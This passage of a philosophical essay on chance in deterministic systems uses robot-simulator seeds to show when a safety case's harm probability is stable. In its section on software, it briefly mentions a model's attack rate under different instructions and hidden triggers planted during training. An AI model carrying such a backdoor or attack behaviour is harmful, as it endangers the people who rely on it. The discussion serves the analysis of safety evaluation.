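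The two levels can also have different events. An *event* in this model is a set of histories, and probabilities attach to events. The four detailed histories form 2⁴ = 16 sets, while the three different coarse histories form only 2³ = 8. "The light is on at the start" is an event at the detailed level but not at the coarse level. The coarse chance of stopping likewise depends only on the coarse past, "moving", and not on whether the robot is in state 1 or 2. List and Pivato think that many arguments against higher-level chance make a category mistake by asking for the probability of a coarse event given a detailed history.

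Schaffer's principles can now apply to coarse histories instead of detailed ones. A moving robot has two possible continuations at the coarse level, so the principles no longer force its chance of stopping to be 0 or 1. But branching doesn't determine that chance, which is 50% if states 1 and 2 get equal weight and 0.2% if state 2 gets only 0.2% of the weight. List and Pivato acknowledge that their main example also permits many different sets of chances, and they prefer one because it is symmetrical.

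In that example, the state is a number s between 0 and 1. At each step, s becomes 2s if it is at most ½, and 2 − 2s otherwise. The coarse description records A if s is at most ½ and B if it is more. Starting from 1/7, the detailed history is

1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7, …

and the coarse one is A, A, B, B, A, B, and so on. There are 2 possible coarse histories after one observation, 4 after two and 8 after three. Each corresponds to an equal share of the starting numbers, so the sequence of As and Bs can behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin. Dividing the numbers into more groups doesn't stop the branching, as long as there are finitely many groups.

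It does stop on a computer, because a computer can store only finitely many digits. If s has 16 binary digits, there are 65,536 starting values, the same as the number of seeds for the robot. Each step uses up one digit, so every run reaches 0 within 17 steps and stays there. The toy robot stops having chances between zero and one even sooner, because once it has been moving for two steps, it must be in state 1 and will never stop.

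The same problem arises more slowly for the delivery robot. If its seed determines a series of visible events, such as whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and each event eliminates half of the remaining seeds, then after 16 events only one seed fits what has happened. A longer seed would take more events to identify. Once only one seed remains, the rest of the delivery has only one possible course, even at street level. The model can therefore allow a 0.2% chance of collision when the robot sets off, but every chance it allows after that point is 0 or 1.

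### Whether higher-level chance is disguised ignorance

List and Pivato deny that chances at a coarse level are just ignorance of the details. They call a probability purely epistemic if it would become 0 or 1 given complete information about the past *at that level*. Before a gambler throws two dice, the probability of two ones is 1/36, and complete information about the table, the dice and earlier throws, described in ordinary terms, would not change it. If he has already thrown them behind a screen, an onlooker's probability is also 1/36, but it becomes 0 or 1 once the onlooker sees the dice. List and Pivato argue that someone who recognises only particle-level chances has to treat both probabilities as ignorance, and so can't distinguish them.

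That difference is real, and it matches the one between the operator who will draw a fresh seed and her colleague whose seed has already been typed in. But the test can give different results at different levels of description. List and Pivato's example of a purely epistemic probability is the chance that a football team wins in an old recording. A viewer who has seen only the first half might put it at 2/3, but complete knowledge of football history would settle who won. If the level of description includes only what has appeared on the screen so far, however, complete information at that level still leaves the second half open, so the 2/3 no longer fails the test.

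A simulator run with a stored seed is much like the recording. At street level, a complete description of the past leaves out what the colleague typed, so the probability stays at 0.2%, but it becomes 0 or 1 at the level of an office worker who can see the keyboard and has the list of seeds that lead to collisions. Passing this test isn't enough to make a number a chance. List and Pivato also require it to satisfy a version of Schaffer's conditions at its own level, including that the laws at that level determine it. The question then becomes which levels have laws.

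They explicitly make no claim about whether a level is itself objective. Higher-level chance is objective relative to a level, even if people use that level only because they can't handle the details. This is consistent, but weaker than a safety engineer may have hoped for. She may want to know whether 0.2% is the robot's real chance of a collision, but in the model that chance differs between the level of the street and the level of the keyboard.

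List and Pivato reply that there may be no most fundamental level of description. They prove that any deterministic system could be a coarse description of an indeterministic one, and that any indeterministic system could be a coarse description of a deterministic one. For the second proof, they imagine a "book" that contains the system's entire history and a "clock" that keeps the place in it. Such a book is only a mathematical possibility for physics, but a recorded computer run is one, and it is hard to see why the run's outcome should be a matter of chance just because a description leaves out the recording.

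### Chance relative to evidence

Handfield and Wilson make the choice of description explicit. On their account, every chance is relative to an *evidence base*, a body of facts E that counts as available:

Ch(A) = C(A | E and T),

where T is the true theory of how chances depend on such facts. If E is the entire past in full detail, this gives Lewis's chances, which are all 0 or 1 in a deterministic world. If E also includes the future, every truth gets 1 and every falsehood gets 0, whatever the laws are. With less detailed evidence, other values become possible. When poker is on television, the percentages on the screen are chances relative to the visible cards, even though the order of the deck has already determined who will win.

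Chances with different evidence bases have to fit together. If someone who knows only the coarse facts learns the finer ones, her new probability must equal the finer chance. Suppose that 100 of the robot's 131 colliding seeds are odd. Then the collision probabilities are

- 131 / 65,536 ≈ 0.20% if E says nothing about the seed
- 100 / 32,768 ≈ 0.31% if E says that it is odd
- 31 / 32,768 ≈ 0.09% if E says that it is even
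- 0 or 1 if E gives the seed itself.

When someone knows the finer chance, it takes priority over the coarse one, so a gambler who has seen the deck should use what he saw. This answers Schaffer's worry that coarse chances would lead people to accept bets they know they will lose.

Handfield and Wilson say that the right evidence base for a conversation is what *could* be known by the methods the speakers have in mind. Poker players have in mind methods that the rules allow, so their evidence base excludes the order of the deck. An honest player can therefore truly say that his chance of winning is one half, while a cheat who has fixed the deck truly tells a friend that the honest player's chance is zero.

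This fits ordinary speech well, but it is less clear that these chances belong to the world. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, counts a probability as objective only if it doesn't depend on our beliefs and evidence, what kind of creatures we are, or how we reason. She rules out even the credences that people ought to have, because those depend on what people know. She finds it harder to say whether probabilities relative to *available* evidence could qualify, since what is available may depend on who is looking. Handfield and Wilson say that the chances in the physics of gases exist because creatures like us couldn't know the facts that would make them 0 or 1. Those chances may therefore reflect a human limitation, even if they are the same for every human being.

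The robot is a harder case for Handfield and Wilson than the gas. Anyone with access to the computer could learn the seed, code and weights by opening the files. If opening them counts as a legitimate method, the chance is 0 or 1, even if no one has run the program, because the outcome follows logically from the available information. If the company banned operators from looking at the files, much as poker players are banned from looking at the deck, its 0.2% would be a chance in their sense, but only because of that rule.

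### Whether the outcome is already settled

Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, thinks the debate over possibility has reached a stalemate. Schaffer reads "possible" as compatible with all the laws and the full history, and his opponents read it as compatible with a coarser description. The word can mean either. Eagle therefore builds an argument around whether an outcome is *settled*:

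1. If an event has a chance strictly between 0 and 1, it is not yet settled whether it will happen.
2. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle everything about the future.
3. So no event in a deterministic world has a chance strictly between 0 and 1.

This is harder to avoid by appealing to levels of description. A coarse description can leave out the facts that settle an outcome, but the outcome is still settled. If a committee has already voted, someone who arrives late may not know the result, but it would be odd for her to say that there is still a chance of it going either way. Similarly, once the computer has the program and seed 40,961, whether the run ends in a collision seems settled, even if we describe the run in terms of streets and pedestrians.

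In 2011, Eagle defended chance in deterministic worlds on the grounds that something has a chance of happening if and only if it *can* happen. In 2019, he looks for ways out of his own argument and finds two.

One way to reconcile determinism with chances between zero and one is to deny that deterministic laws are settled in advance. Many philosophers think that laws are just summaries of patterns in everything that ever happens. If so, the laws partly depend on the future. For example, if about half of all coin tosses in a deterministic world land heads, the chance of heads is 50%. Halfway through that world's history, there is a tiny chance that all the remaining tosses will land heads. If they did, the pattern would be different, and so would the laws. On this view, the laws are not yet settled at that point, so they can't determine what will happen.

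This doesn't work for a simulator, whatever its merits for physics. A programmer wrote the simulator's rules before the run started, so nobody has to discover them by summarising everything that happens in the street, and a surprising run would not change them. One could still hold that the laws governing the hardware are unsettled, but that would only affect whether the machine runs the program correctly, not how the program ends when it is run correctly.

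The other response, which Handfield and Wilson give, is that "chance" and "settled" both change their meaning with the conversation. Each premise of Eagle's argument may then be true in some conversation without both being true in the same one. But Eagle points out that stating the argument brings up determinism, which creates a conversation in which its conclusion is true. He wonders whether a defence that disappears whenever someone raises the question is enough. This is a serious problem for a safety case, whose readers may well ask about seeds. Eagle concludes that his opponents can still resist the argument on principle if they accept one of these controversial views.

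### Explanation and counterfactuals

Emery's main reason for believing in chances in deterministic worlds is that scientists use probabilities to explain things. For example, a gas in one half of a box spreads out to fill it, and physicists explain why they never see the reverse by saying that it is possible but extremely improbable. What scientists believe or know about a gas has nothing to do with why it behaves as it does. Emery concludes that if probabilities explain that behaviour, they must be objective. She sets aside the argument that scientists need objective probabilities to make predictions, because rational credences would be enough for that.

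The obvious reply, which she attributes to Schaffer among others, is that the molecules' exact starting positions and the laws of motion explain the behaviour without probabilities. She answers that probabilistic explanations are standard in science, so we should reject them only for a good reason.

Both kinds of explanation are available for the robot. Suppose that 100,000 deliveries with freshly drawn seeds end in 205 collisions. We can explain the total by listing every seed drawn and running the program on each, or by pointing out that 131 of the 65,536 possible seeds lead to a collision and that the draws were spread roughly evenly over the seeds. The second explanation is shorter and, unlike the list, would apply equally well to the next 100,000 deliveries. But it needs only the proportion of colliding seeds and the actual frequency of each seed. Emery's argument would still have to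 show that a chance, in addition to these facts, helps explain the total.

Aidan Lyon proposed in 2011 that probabilities like these are neither chances nor credences. As List and Pivato summarise his view, they are *counterfactual probabilities*, which mainly convey what would have happened otherwise. So if seed 40,961 causes a collision, the 0.2% means that the run was unusual, since almost any other seed would have avoided it. An engineer can check this by running the other seeds, which no one could do with the molecules of a gas. This reading suits accident investigations, because a collision that happens with one seed in 500 probably calls for a different response from one that happens with nearly all of them. Its weakness is that "almost any" still requires weighting the alternatives. It also leaves open how confident anyone should be about the next run.

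Hoefer's 2007 account ties chances more closely to what actually happens. Handfield and Wilson describe it as the closest to their own because it also allows the same event to have different chances in different contexts, but in Hoefer's account only regularities in actual events make a statement about chance true. In later work, Roman Frigg and Hoefer argue that rules stated in the terms of genetics, engineering or meteorology can give chances just as legitimately as rules about particles. This approach suits a program that has run thousands of times. The standard difficulty is the single case. If the robot makes only one delivery before it is scrapped, its collision rate can only be 0 or 1. Handfield and Wilson think that Hoefer's account faces a version of this problem and can't treat a chance as belonging to the set-up itself.

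### Why a stored seed is different from a gas

List and Pivato admit that higher-level chance would be at most "an idle theoretical curiosity" if people could easily do without higher-level descriptions. They therefore argue that such descriptions are usually indispensable, but most of their reasons are much weaker for a computer.

One reason given for assigning chances between zero and one to deterministic systems is missing information. No one can record the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, but a network's weights and seed are already stored in files. Another reason is chaos, where tiny measurement errors soon ruin any prediction. That doesn't apply to a whole-number seed such as 40,961, which can be copied exactly. Results can still vary on shared servers, but engineers can record or control at least some of the causes.

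List and Pivato also appeal to the amount of calculation. Blue dye spreads through still water through the jostling of trillions of particles, which is extremely hard to model, but a single equation for the dye's concentration easily gives the useful answer. For the robot, a detailed prediction requires only one run of a program that the engineer is going to run anyway. Someone who has done all 65,536 runs can remove the risk by deleting the 131 colliding seeds from the permitted list, because the other 65,405 never cause a collision under the same conditions. An operator who has that list and uses seed 40,961 without checking it can't excuse a collision by saying that the chance was only 0.2%. Even the philosophers who accept coarse chances agree that finer information takes priority when someone has it.

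These points are strongest inside the simulator. On a real street, the starting state includes pedestrians, weather and other drivers, whose exact condition nobody has recorded. The detailed state is then as inaccessible as that of the gas, even though the network is still a list of stored numbers. A coarse chance is easier to defend there because of uncertainty about the street, which the engineer's count of seeds doesn't measure.

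Glynn's argument about genetics offers the best remaining reason to use a coarse level of description inside the simulator. A safety case usually concerns a kind of situation, such as any delivery on this street with a newly drawn seed, and one replay doesn't show how often that kind of situation ends badly. But a claim about a kind of situation still requires weights for the different ways it can arise. Mendel grew some 29,000 pea plants, and the recurring 3:1 ratios are evidence that those weights are stable in nature. For the robot, the weights depend on how the operator picks seeds. Her habits would matter little only if every small range of seeds contained the same share of collisions, a property called microconstancy.

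## How dynamics can fix a probability: the method of arbitrary functions

The idea behind microconstancy comes from an argument about wheels of fortune that philosophers call the *method of arbitrary functions*. Rosenthal (2012), in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, traces it to Johannes von Kries, who set it out informally in 1886. Henri Poincaré gave the first rigorous example ten years later, and Eberhard Hopf gave the first systematic treatment in the 1930s. The argument explains how a wheel that obeys exact mechanical laws can come up red about half the time, whoever spins it. Applied to harm instead of red, it gives a condition under which the probability of harm hardly depends on the input measure.

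### The wheel

Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, describes a wheel with 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red. A fixed pointer starts at the edge of a black pocket. The croupier gives the wheel a starting speed of v degrees per second, and friction slows it at a constant rate δ (delta). The wheel stops after v/δ seconds, and by then it has turned through

v² / 2δ

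degrees. Each pocket takes up 10 degrees. The wheel therefore stops on black if this total is between 0 and 10, on red if it is between 10 and 20, on black again between 20 and 30, and so on.

Suppose the wheel slows by 20 degrees per second every second. If it starts at 360 degrees per second, it makes exactly nine turns, and slightly faster spins end as follows.

| Starting speed (degrees per second) | Total turn (degrees) | Colour |
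|---|---|---|
| 360.0 to 360.6 | 3,240 to 3,250 | black |
| 360.6 to 361.1 | 3,250 to 3,260 | red |
| 361.1 to 361.7 | 3,260 to 3,270 | black |
| 720.0 to 720.3 | 12,960 to 12,970 | black |
| 720.3 to 720.6 | 12,970 to 12,980 | red |

A croupier who spins at a speed of about 360 and wants red has to control that speed to about one part in 650. At twice the speed, the bands of speed that give red are half as wide, so she needs even finer control.

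In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens calls the rule that takes each starting speed to 1 for red or 0 for black the wheel's *evolution function*. It is an outcome function with one input and two outcomes. The function is *microconstant* because any small range of speeds, as long as it isn't too small, contains the same proportion of speeds that lead to red. That proportion, the *strike ratio*, is one half here. If a third of the wheel's sections were red instead, the strike ratio for red would be one third. The evolution function of a wheel that wobbled as it turned might not be microconstant.

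Microconstancy can hold only over ranges that are not too small. Every speed between 360.1 and 360.2 gives black, so a range that narrow contains no red. Rosenthal points out that no choice of wheel avoids this problem. By a theorem of Henri Lebesgue, if one zooms in far enough on almost any starting condition, the share of nearby conditions with a given outcome approaches either 0 or 1.

A gentle croupier's speeds might vary widely around 300 degrees per second, and a vigorous one's around 700. Each is about as likely to land in a red band as in the black band beside it, because neither is much more likely to spin at one speed than at another half a degree per second away. Both therefore get red about half the time. A machine that always spins at 360.3 gets black every time, so the distribution of speeds can't be completely arbitrary. It has to be nearly flat across neighbouring bands, a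 property Strevens calls *macroperiodicity*.

Poincaré and Hopf handled the exceptions by taking a limit. For any distribution that has a density, the probability of red approaches one half as the number of pockets grows, the friction shrinks, or the speeds increase. Strevens doubts that we can learn much about a real wheel from the last of these limits, since a human croupier never exceeds a certain speed and the wheel's behaviour beyond it has no bearing on her results. Gallow adds that at speeds close to that of light the wheel would fuse with the air and vaporise, so there would be no winning colour. A bound on the error at ordinary speeds avoids both objections.

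### How large the error can be

Divide the range of inputs into cells of width d, and suppose that harmful inputs make up the same share r of every cell. Let f be the input density (the probability per unit of input), and let V be its *total variation*, the sum of all its rises and falls.

In one cell, let a be the average of f over the harmful inputs and b its average over the harmless ones. The harmful inputs have a total length of rd, so the probability of meeting one of them is rda. The probability of the whole cell is rda + (1 − r)db. If harm took exactly its share of that probability, it would get r times the total. The error in this cell is therefore

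rda − r[rda + (1 − r)db] = r(1 − r)d(a − b).

The two averages can't differ by more than f varies within the cell. Adding up the cells gives a bound on the difference between the harm probability p and the share r:

|p − r| ≤ r(1 − r)dV.

A normal distribution with standard deviation s rises from zero to a peak of about 0.4/s and falls back to zero, so V is about 0.8/s. If each cell is a tenth of a standard deviation wide, dV is about 0.08. For r = 1/2, the error is at most 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, so the probability is between 48% and 52%. For r equal to one in a million, the error is at most about 8% of r, so the harm probability is between 0.92 and 1.08 in a million.

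These are worst cases, reached only if the harmful inputs lie where the density is highest in every cell, on both the rising and falling sides of the curve. If they lie in the same position in each cell, the errors on the two sides nearly cancel.

For whole-number inputs such as seeds, the same bound holds if V is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of neighbouring values. Suppose that every block of 500 seeds contains exactly one that makes the delivery robot collide, and that an operator uses all the seeds below 1,250 equally often. Her distribution has a single drop of 1/1,250, so V is 1/1,250 and her collision rate differs from 0.2% by at most 0.08 percentage points. Her seeds include either two or three that cause a collision, so her actual rate is 0.16% or 0.24%. If an operator always types 40,961, the distribution jumps from 0 to 1 and back, so V is 2. The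 bound on the error is then almost 2, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

### A rare harm in one place

The same one-in-a-million probability of harm could come from a single block of inputs. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution and harm occurs whenever an input is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of harm is also about one in a million, but it is far more sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

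| Change in the inputs | Harm spread evenly over cells, per million | Harm in one block, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 to 1.08 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation 10% larger | 0.93 to 1.07 | 7.9 |
| Average higher by half a standard deviation | 0.92 to 1.08 | 10.7 |

A 10% wider distribution makes the clustered harm about eight times as likely but has almost no effect on the scattered one. Both harms start out equally rare, so rarity doesn't explain why the clustered harm's probability is so much more sensitive. When harm is evenly spread, the largest possible error is about the same fraction of r whether r is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

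The engineer can't easily solve this problem by measuring the inputs more carefully. With 10,000 recorded inputs, she would know the standard deviation to within a percent or two, but only about one in a hundred samples of that size would contain any input beyond 4.75 standard deviations. She would therefore have to assume that the curve is still normal that far out, where all the harm occurs.

When harm is rare, checking whether the harm set is evenly spread takes many runs. To estimate a share of one in a million to within about 10%, an engineer needs around 100 failures, which means 100 million runs for each cell. The robot collides often enough that she can check by splitting its 65,536 seeds into eight equal blocks and counting the collisions in each. If the 131 colliding seeds are scattered, each block should contain about 16, give or take a few. If one block has 90 of them, she shouldn't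 quote 0.2% to an operator whose seeds might all come from that block.

Clustering also affects how harms bunch in time. A tired croupier may spin a little more slowly each time, so her successive speeds are closely related. Strevens explains that the colours can still be independent, as long as the joint distribution of successive speeds is smooth on the scale of the bands. Two spins at around 360 degrees per second that differ by 10 are about 18 bands apart, and the colour of one is almost no help in predicting the colour of the other. But when the harm set is one block, related inputs tend to fall in it together. A fleet of robots that meets one harmful input on Monday morning may meet a hundred by lunchtime, even if the yearly average exactly matches the figure in the safety case.

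### Tossed coins

Gallow uses Joseph Keller's 1986 model of a coin toss, in which the coin rises, falls back to its starting height and lands without bouncing. Two starting conditions matter, the upward speed U and the rate of spin A. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, the coin is in the air for 2U/g seconds and makes 2AU/g turns. An upward speed of 2.45 metres per second keeps it in the air for half a second. At 40 turns per second it makes 20 full turns and lands with its starting side up. At 41 it makes 20.5 and lands with the other side up. On a chart of U against A, the combinations that give heads form thin curved stripes, and a person who can't control the toss precisely enough to aim for a stripe gets heads about half the time.

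In 2007, Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published an analysis that also allows for precession, the turning of the coin's spin axis during flight. They found that a tossed coin is slightly more likely to land on the side that faced up at the start, with a probability of about 51%, as Gallow reports. Reasoning only from the similarity of the two faces would give 50%. The extra percentage point comes from the mechanics of tossing, which supports the idea that dynamics can fix the value of a probability and not merely justify a guess based on symmetry. The bias is hard to notice because it takes about 10,000 tosses for one percentage point to amount to two standard errors. If the coin is equally likely to start with heads or tails facing up, the bias cancels and the probability of heads is 50%.

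Diaconis and his colleagues also described a coin-tossing machine that controls the launch so precisely that the coin always lands the same way up as it started. The coin obeys the same laws, but the machine's launches all fall within one stripe. David Lewis had asked whether quantum effects would disturb a toss enough to make its outcome a matter of fundamental chance, and Gallow thinks the machine settles the question, since they evidently don't. He also admits that the machine gives the sceptic a strong argument, because a human toss might have exactly the same launch as one of the machine's, and the only difference would then seem to be what we know about it. An operator who types a seed is in much the same position as the machine.

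### Scattered and clustered harm in software

For a network in a simulator, the starting conditions include the seed, the instructions, and hidden inputs such as thread timing. The harm set can be scattered with respect to one of these and clustered with respect to another.

The method is most promising for seeds. Gallow describes a slot machine with a pseudo-random generator that starts from a seed between 0 and 1. At each pull of the lever, it multiplies the current number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps only the part after the decimal point. A pull pays out if the new number is between 0.222 and 0.223. Gallow suggests trying 100,000 evenly spaced seeds with a multiplier of 9,245.8698 and looking at the 300th pull. About 100 of the seeds pay out, and they are scattered across the whole range, much as one would expect with a strike ratio of one in a thousand.

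The stripes in this example are far finer than a computer can store. Each pull multiplies the difference between two seeds by more than 9,000, so a 16-digit calculation uses up the seed's digits after about four pulls, and rounding errors affect every later result. For a stored seed, microconstancy must therefore be a claim about counts in blocks of neighbouring values, as in the robot example, and an engineer can check it only by running the program with its actual rounding. The rule for when a slot machine pays out is also much simpler than the rule for when a robot collides.

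Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated CARLA scenarios ten times each. In nearly a third of them, the number of safety violations varied between runs, so harmful and harmless thread timings seem to lie close together there. In the rest, all ten runs had the same number. The share of timings that lead to a violation therefore differs greatly between scenarios, and no single strike ratio covers the whole set. Ten runs are too few to show whether the share is steady within one scenario.

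Instructions are the clearest case of clustering. In AISI's earlier tests, an edit to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's attack rate from 12% to 0.4%. If harmful combinations made up the same share of every region of the input space, that edit would have made almost no difference. Hidden triggers planted during training are even more extreme, because the harm can depend on one phrase. The smoothness condition is also doubtful for instructions. People copy prompts from each other, and a company may send the same system prompt millions of times, so the distribution of instructions has tall spikes, unlike a croupier's smooth distribution of speeds.

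A tester can still use microconstancy within each kind of input. If fresh seeds give a stable 12% under one instruction and 0.4% under the other, the generator and the network may largely fix those two rates. The overall rate also depends on how often each instruction is used. It is 6.2% if the two are equally common and 1.6% if only one run in ten uses the more dangerous one. A safety case should therefore list the two rates separately and include the source of the assumed mix of instructions.

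### Where the input distribution comes from

The theorem derives a probability of harm from a probability distribution over inputs. Rosenthal summarizes the objection to this as "probabilities in—probabilities out". Anyone using the method to explain what a probability *is* in a deterministic world must also explain the input distribution. Philosophers have tried interpreting it as credences or as frequencies, and have also tried doing without it.

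Leonard Savage took the input distribution to be a particular person's credences. People with very different opinions about a wheel's speed will have nearly the same credence in black if each person's opinion is spread over many bands. But a person may have an opinion with sharp peaks at certain speeds, be wrong about how the wheel works, or have no opinion about speeds at all. In *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, Myrvold (2010) develops Savage's suggestion by restricting it to reasonable credences that take account of the dynamics. He calls the resulting probabilities *epistemic chances*. People who began with different reasonable opinions end up with closer credences because of the dynamics, and if they still disagree about black, one value can be more correct than another.

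Gallow thinks that this restriction is still too weak. A croupier with good evidence that the next spin will land on black could reasonably have a spiky credence over speeds, but her evidence doesn't change the wheel or the chance of black. He therefore starts with the credences that would be reasonable without any evidence, and updates them only on the wheel's dynamics. He has to assume that, without evidence, it is unreasonable to put much more credence in one range of speeds than in a nearly identical range next to it. This assumption is weaker than the classical principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in all possibilities, but it is enough to rule out the spikes. Radical subjectivists would reject even this weaker assumption.

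On this account, one event can have several chances. In Gallow's slot-machine example, the casino's owners take six randomly selected seeds and roll a die to decide which one to use. Exactly one of the six would make the machine pay out on the 300th pull. The chance of that payout is about 1 in 1,000 relative to the rule that leads from the seed to the payout, and 1 in 6 relative to the rule that leads from the die to the payout. Gallow accepts both chances but explains why someone who knows all of this should assign the payout a probability of 1/6. Her knowledge of the six seeds is inadmissible for the smaller chance because it bears on which seed is in the machine. If a company picks its robot's seed from a shortlist of six, one of which causes a collision, it should also assign a collision a probability of 1/6, even if only one seed in 500 is dangerous overall.

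Strevens wants an account of probability that doesn't rely on credences. He begins with a weakness in the view that probabilities are actual frequencies. If people make 10,000 draws from an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls, and by a fluke 90% of the draws are red, then on this view the probability of red is 90%. Yet if they had made another 500 draws, about half would probably have been red. He thinks a genuine probability should support such claims about trials that nobody carried out.

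On Strevens's account, the probability of an outcome equals its strike ratio if the dynamics are microconstant, the starting conditions in nearly all long series of actual trials are smoothly distributed, and that smoothness is robust. Robust means that the starting conditions would still have been smoothly distributed if people had made other trials, or the same trials under somewhat different circumstances. None of these three requirements refers to a probability distribution over starting conditions. For coins, Strevens bases the robustness on physiology. A person's arm will almost always produce a smooth spread of spins over 500 tosses, whatever state she is in beforehand and whatever the timing. Her average spin may drift from day to day without affecting the probability of heads.

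The method of arbitrary functions suits wheels and coins better than seeds. A person spinning a wheel or tossing a coin can hardly produce a spiky distribution of speeds, but typed seeds can easily have one, because an operator who likes 0, 1 and 42 will keep typing them. A different operator may have other favourites. If the seeds come from a hardware entropy source, smoothness is much more plausible, and engineers can test it by counting the seeds the source produces.

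The phrase "almost always" leaves a gap in Strevens's account, because it requires a way to measure how many of the possible alternatives behave as the account requires. Strevens uses ordinary measures of time, distance and other physical quantities, and argues that these are not implicitly probabilities. Rosenthal replies that a theory that still has to justify a measure over possible worlds has not yet identified what makes probability statements true.

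Rosenthal explores leaving the distribution out altogether. On this view, the probability of red is the share of starting conditions that lead to red, provided that the share is about the same in every region that isn't too small. The difficulty is a wheel whose speeds follow a stable but spiky distribution, so that red comes up 80% of the time even though only half of the starting conditions lead to red. Rosenthal replies, with an argument he also finds in von Kries, that a stable spike needs an explanation. Something must be making the speeds cluster, and a better description of the experiment would start earlier and include it. He concedes that this makes the theory partly immune to evidence. It could also force us to say that a throw of a die begins with the gambler's whole body and its surroundings.

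Rosenthal considers the choice of measure a deeper problem. The share of starting conditions that lead to red depends on how one measures those conditions. Take a quantity, "speed\*", that also determines the result but stretches every red band and shrinks every black one. Equal ranges of speed\* then contain more red than black, and stretching harder can give red any share short of 1. The probability of red is therefore definite only if there is a reason to prefer speed to speed\*. Rosenthal hopes that standard quantities are preferable because they give the simplest overall formulation of physics, but he leaves the question open. In the physics of gases, measures that the dynamics leave unchanged are another candidate.

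The problem is worse for software, where distorted quantities are easy to build. A programmer can insert a table that replaces each typed seed with another before the run begins, arranged so that typed seeds 0 to 130 are exactly the ones that cause a collision. The total is still 131 in 65,536, but the scattered harm set has become a block. Nothing in physics makes one numbering more natural than the other. The probability of harm depends on which numbers people or machines will actually supply, which the program doesn't determine.

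### Whether the objectivity comes from the dynamics

de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the method has raised false hopes. She considers the three senses in which people call a probability objective, namely that it describes the world, that some people can be more right about it than others, and that it barely changes with the detailed assumptions. In her view the dynamics of a system, as dynamics, don't confer objectivity in any of them.

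On describing the world, she argues that the method can't turn an opinion into a fact about the wheel. The method is a mathematical theorem whose only probability function is the one over starting conditions, and the interpretation of that function comes from outside the theorem. The theorem is about frequencies of red-producing speeds if the function stands for frequencies, and about credences if it stands for someone's credences. One can introduce a second function for the colours themselves, but its interpretation also has to come from outside.

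De Canson considers whether people can be wrong by comparing the wheel with an urn that holds six balls, numbered 1 to 6. The odd balls are white and the even ones blue. Someone who gives each odd ball a probability of 0.1 should give white a probability of 0.3. If they instead give white 0.5 because they don't know which balls are white, they have two different credences in the same state of affairs. De Canson agrees that this is a mistake, and that people make the same mistake when their credences about speeds and colours don't match. But the rule against holding two credences in one state of affairs is completely general, and it applies even to the urn, where nothing moves. The wheel's dynamics only determine which speeds go with which colours, as the paint determines which balls are which colour.

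She accepts that the method shows some probabilities to be stable, but denies that stability is a kind of objectivity. Small changes at the start of a chaotic system produce large changes at the end, which makes the system's properties hard to determine but no less objective. She also thinks the stability comes from coarse-graining, the grouping of many detailed possibilities under a few outcomes. Both a moving wheel and a static urn involve such a grouping.

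Her point about interpretation is correct, and it also applies to the robot, because a list of the seeds that lead to collisions doesn't contain a probability, however evenly those seeds are spread.

The best reply on behalf of the method is that its defenders seldom rely on the theorem alone. Strevens adds empirical facts about how people spin wheels. de Canson could respond that the frequencies, and not the dynamics, then make the probability objective, but facts about smoothness don't determine a number. Gallow mentions a wheel with more friction in its black regions than in its red ones, which stops on black more than half the time. Its pockets are still equal and its croupiers have the same habits, so the probability has changed only because the dynamics have. As de Canson says, other groupings could have fixed the number in some other system, but on this wheel the dynamics fix it.

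The urn is also a weaker parallel than it looks. Half its balls are white, but the credences in de Canson's example give white a probability of 0.3, so the grouping doesn't make the result stable by itself. The result would be stable if neighbouring numbers had to have similar probabilities, but nothing about an urn requires that. The speeds of a croupier's spins do have something like this smoothness, because she is physically unable to reliably produce one speed and avoid those next to it.

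The credences in Gallow's account don't have to affect the wheel's motion either. He says that the dynamics explain why red comes up about half the time, while the credences show only that this frequency was to be expected. A critic may object that this leaves out the actual starting speeds. But no one could use those speeds to work out what to expect from the next 10,000 trials, just as no one could use a list of the robot's past seeds to do so.

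de Canson herself identifies a practical use for the method that doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. It tells experimenters when they can repeat an experiment without reproducing its exact starting conditions. That is valuable for driving simulators whose runs vary with thread timing. If collisions are finely and evenly scattered over the possible timings, a second laboratory may fail to reproduce any particular crash and still find the same crash rate. If they are clustered, a faster computer could change the rate even though the scenario and the driving network are identical.

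## What statistical mechanics adds: a measure over initial states

In Rosenthal's example of speed and speed\*, the share of starting conditions that leads to an outcome depends on how one measures those conditions. For gases, one way of measuring them stands out because the motion of the particles leaves the measure unchanged. Classical statistical mechanics uses this measure to get probabilities from Newton's deterministic laws. One might hope to get objective harm probabilities for a simulated world in the same way.

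### Volumes that the motion preserves

The exact state of n particles consists of 6n numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Each state is a point in a 6n-dimensional space called *phase space*, and Newton's laws determine the path the point follows.

A particle of mass 1 moves freely along a line. The states with a position between 0 and 1 metre and a velocity between 1 and 2 metres per second fill a square of area 1. One second later, the slowest of these particles have moved 1 metre and the fastest have moved 2, so the square has become a parallelogram. Its base and height are still 1, so its area is too. Liouville's theorem extends this result to any number of particles that conserve energy. Their motion may bend or stretch a region of phase space, but it preserves the region's volume.

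If probability is spread evenly over phase space at noon, it will still be spread evenly at one o'clock, so the probabilities don't depend on an arbitrary choice of moment. The motion preserves this even spread, but it preserves other measures too. For example, a pendulum hanging at rest stays at rest, so the motion also preserves a measure that puts all the probability on that state.

A *macrostate* is a coarse description, such as "all the gas is in the left half of the box", and it corresponds to a region of phase space. The larger the region, the higher the macrostate's *entropy*. If we record only which half of the box each of ten particles is in, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. Each takes up the same volume of phase space because the halves are the same size. Of these arrangements, 252 have five particles on each side, and only one has all ten on the left.

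| Particles | Share of volume with 40% to 60% on the left | Share with all on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | 96.5% | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9999999% | 1 in 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

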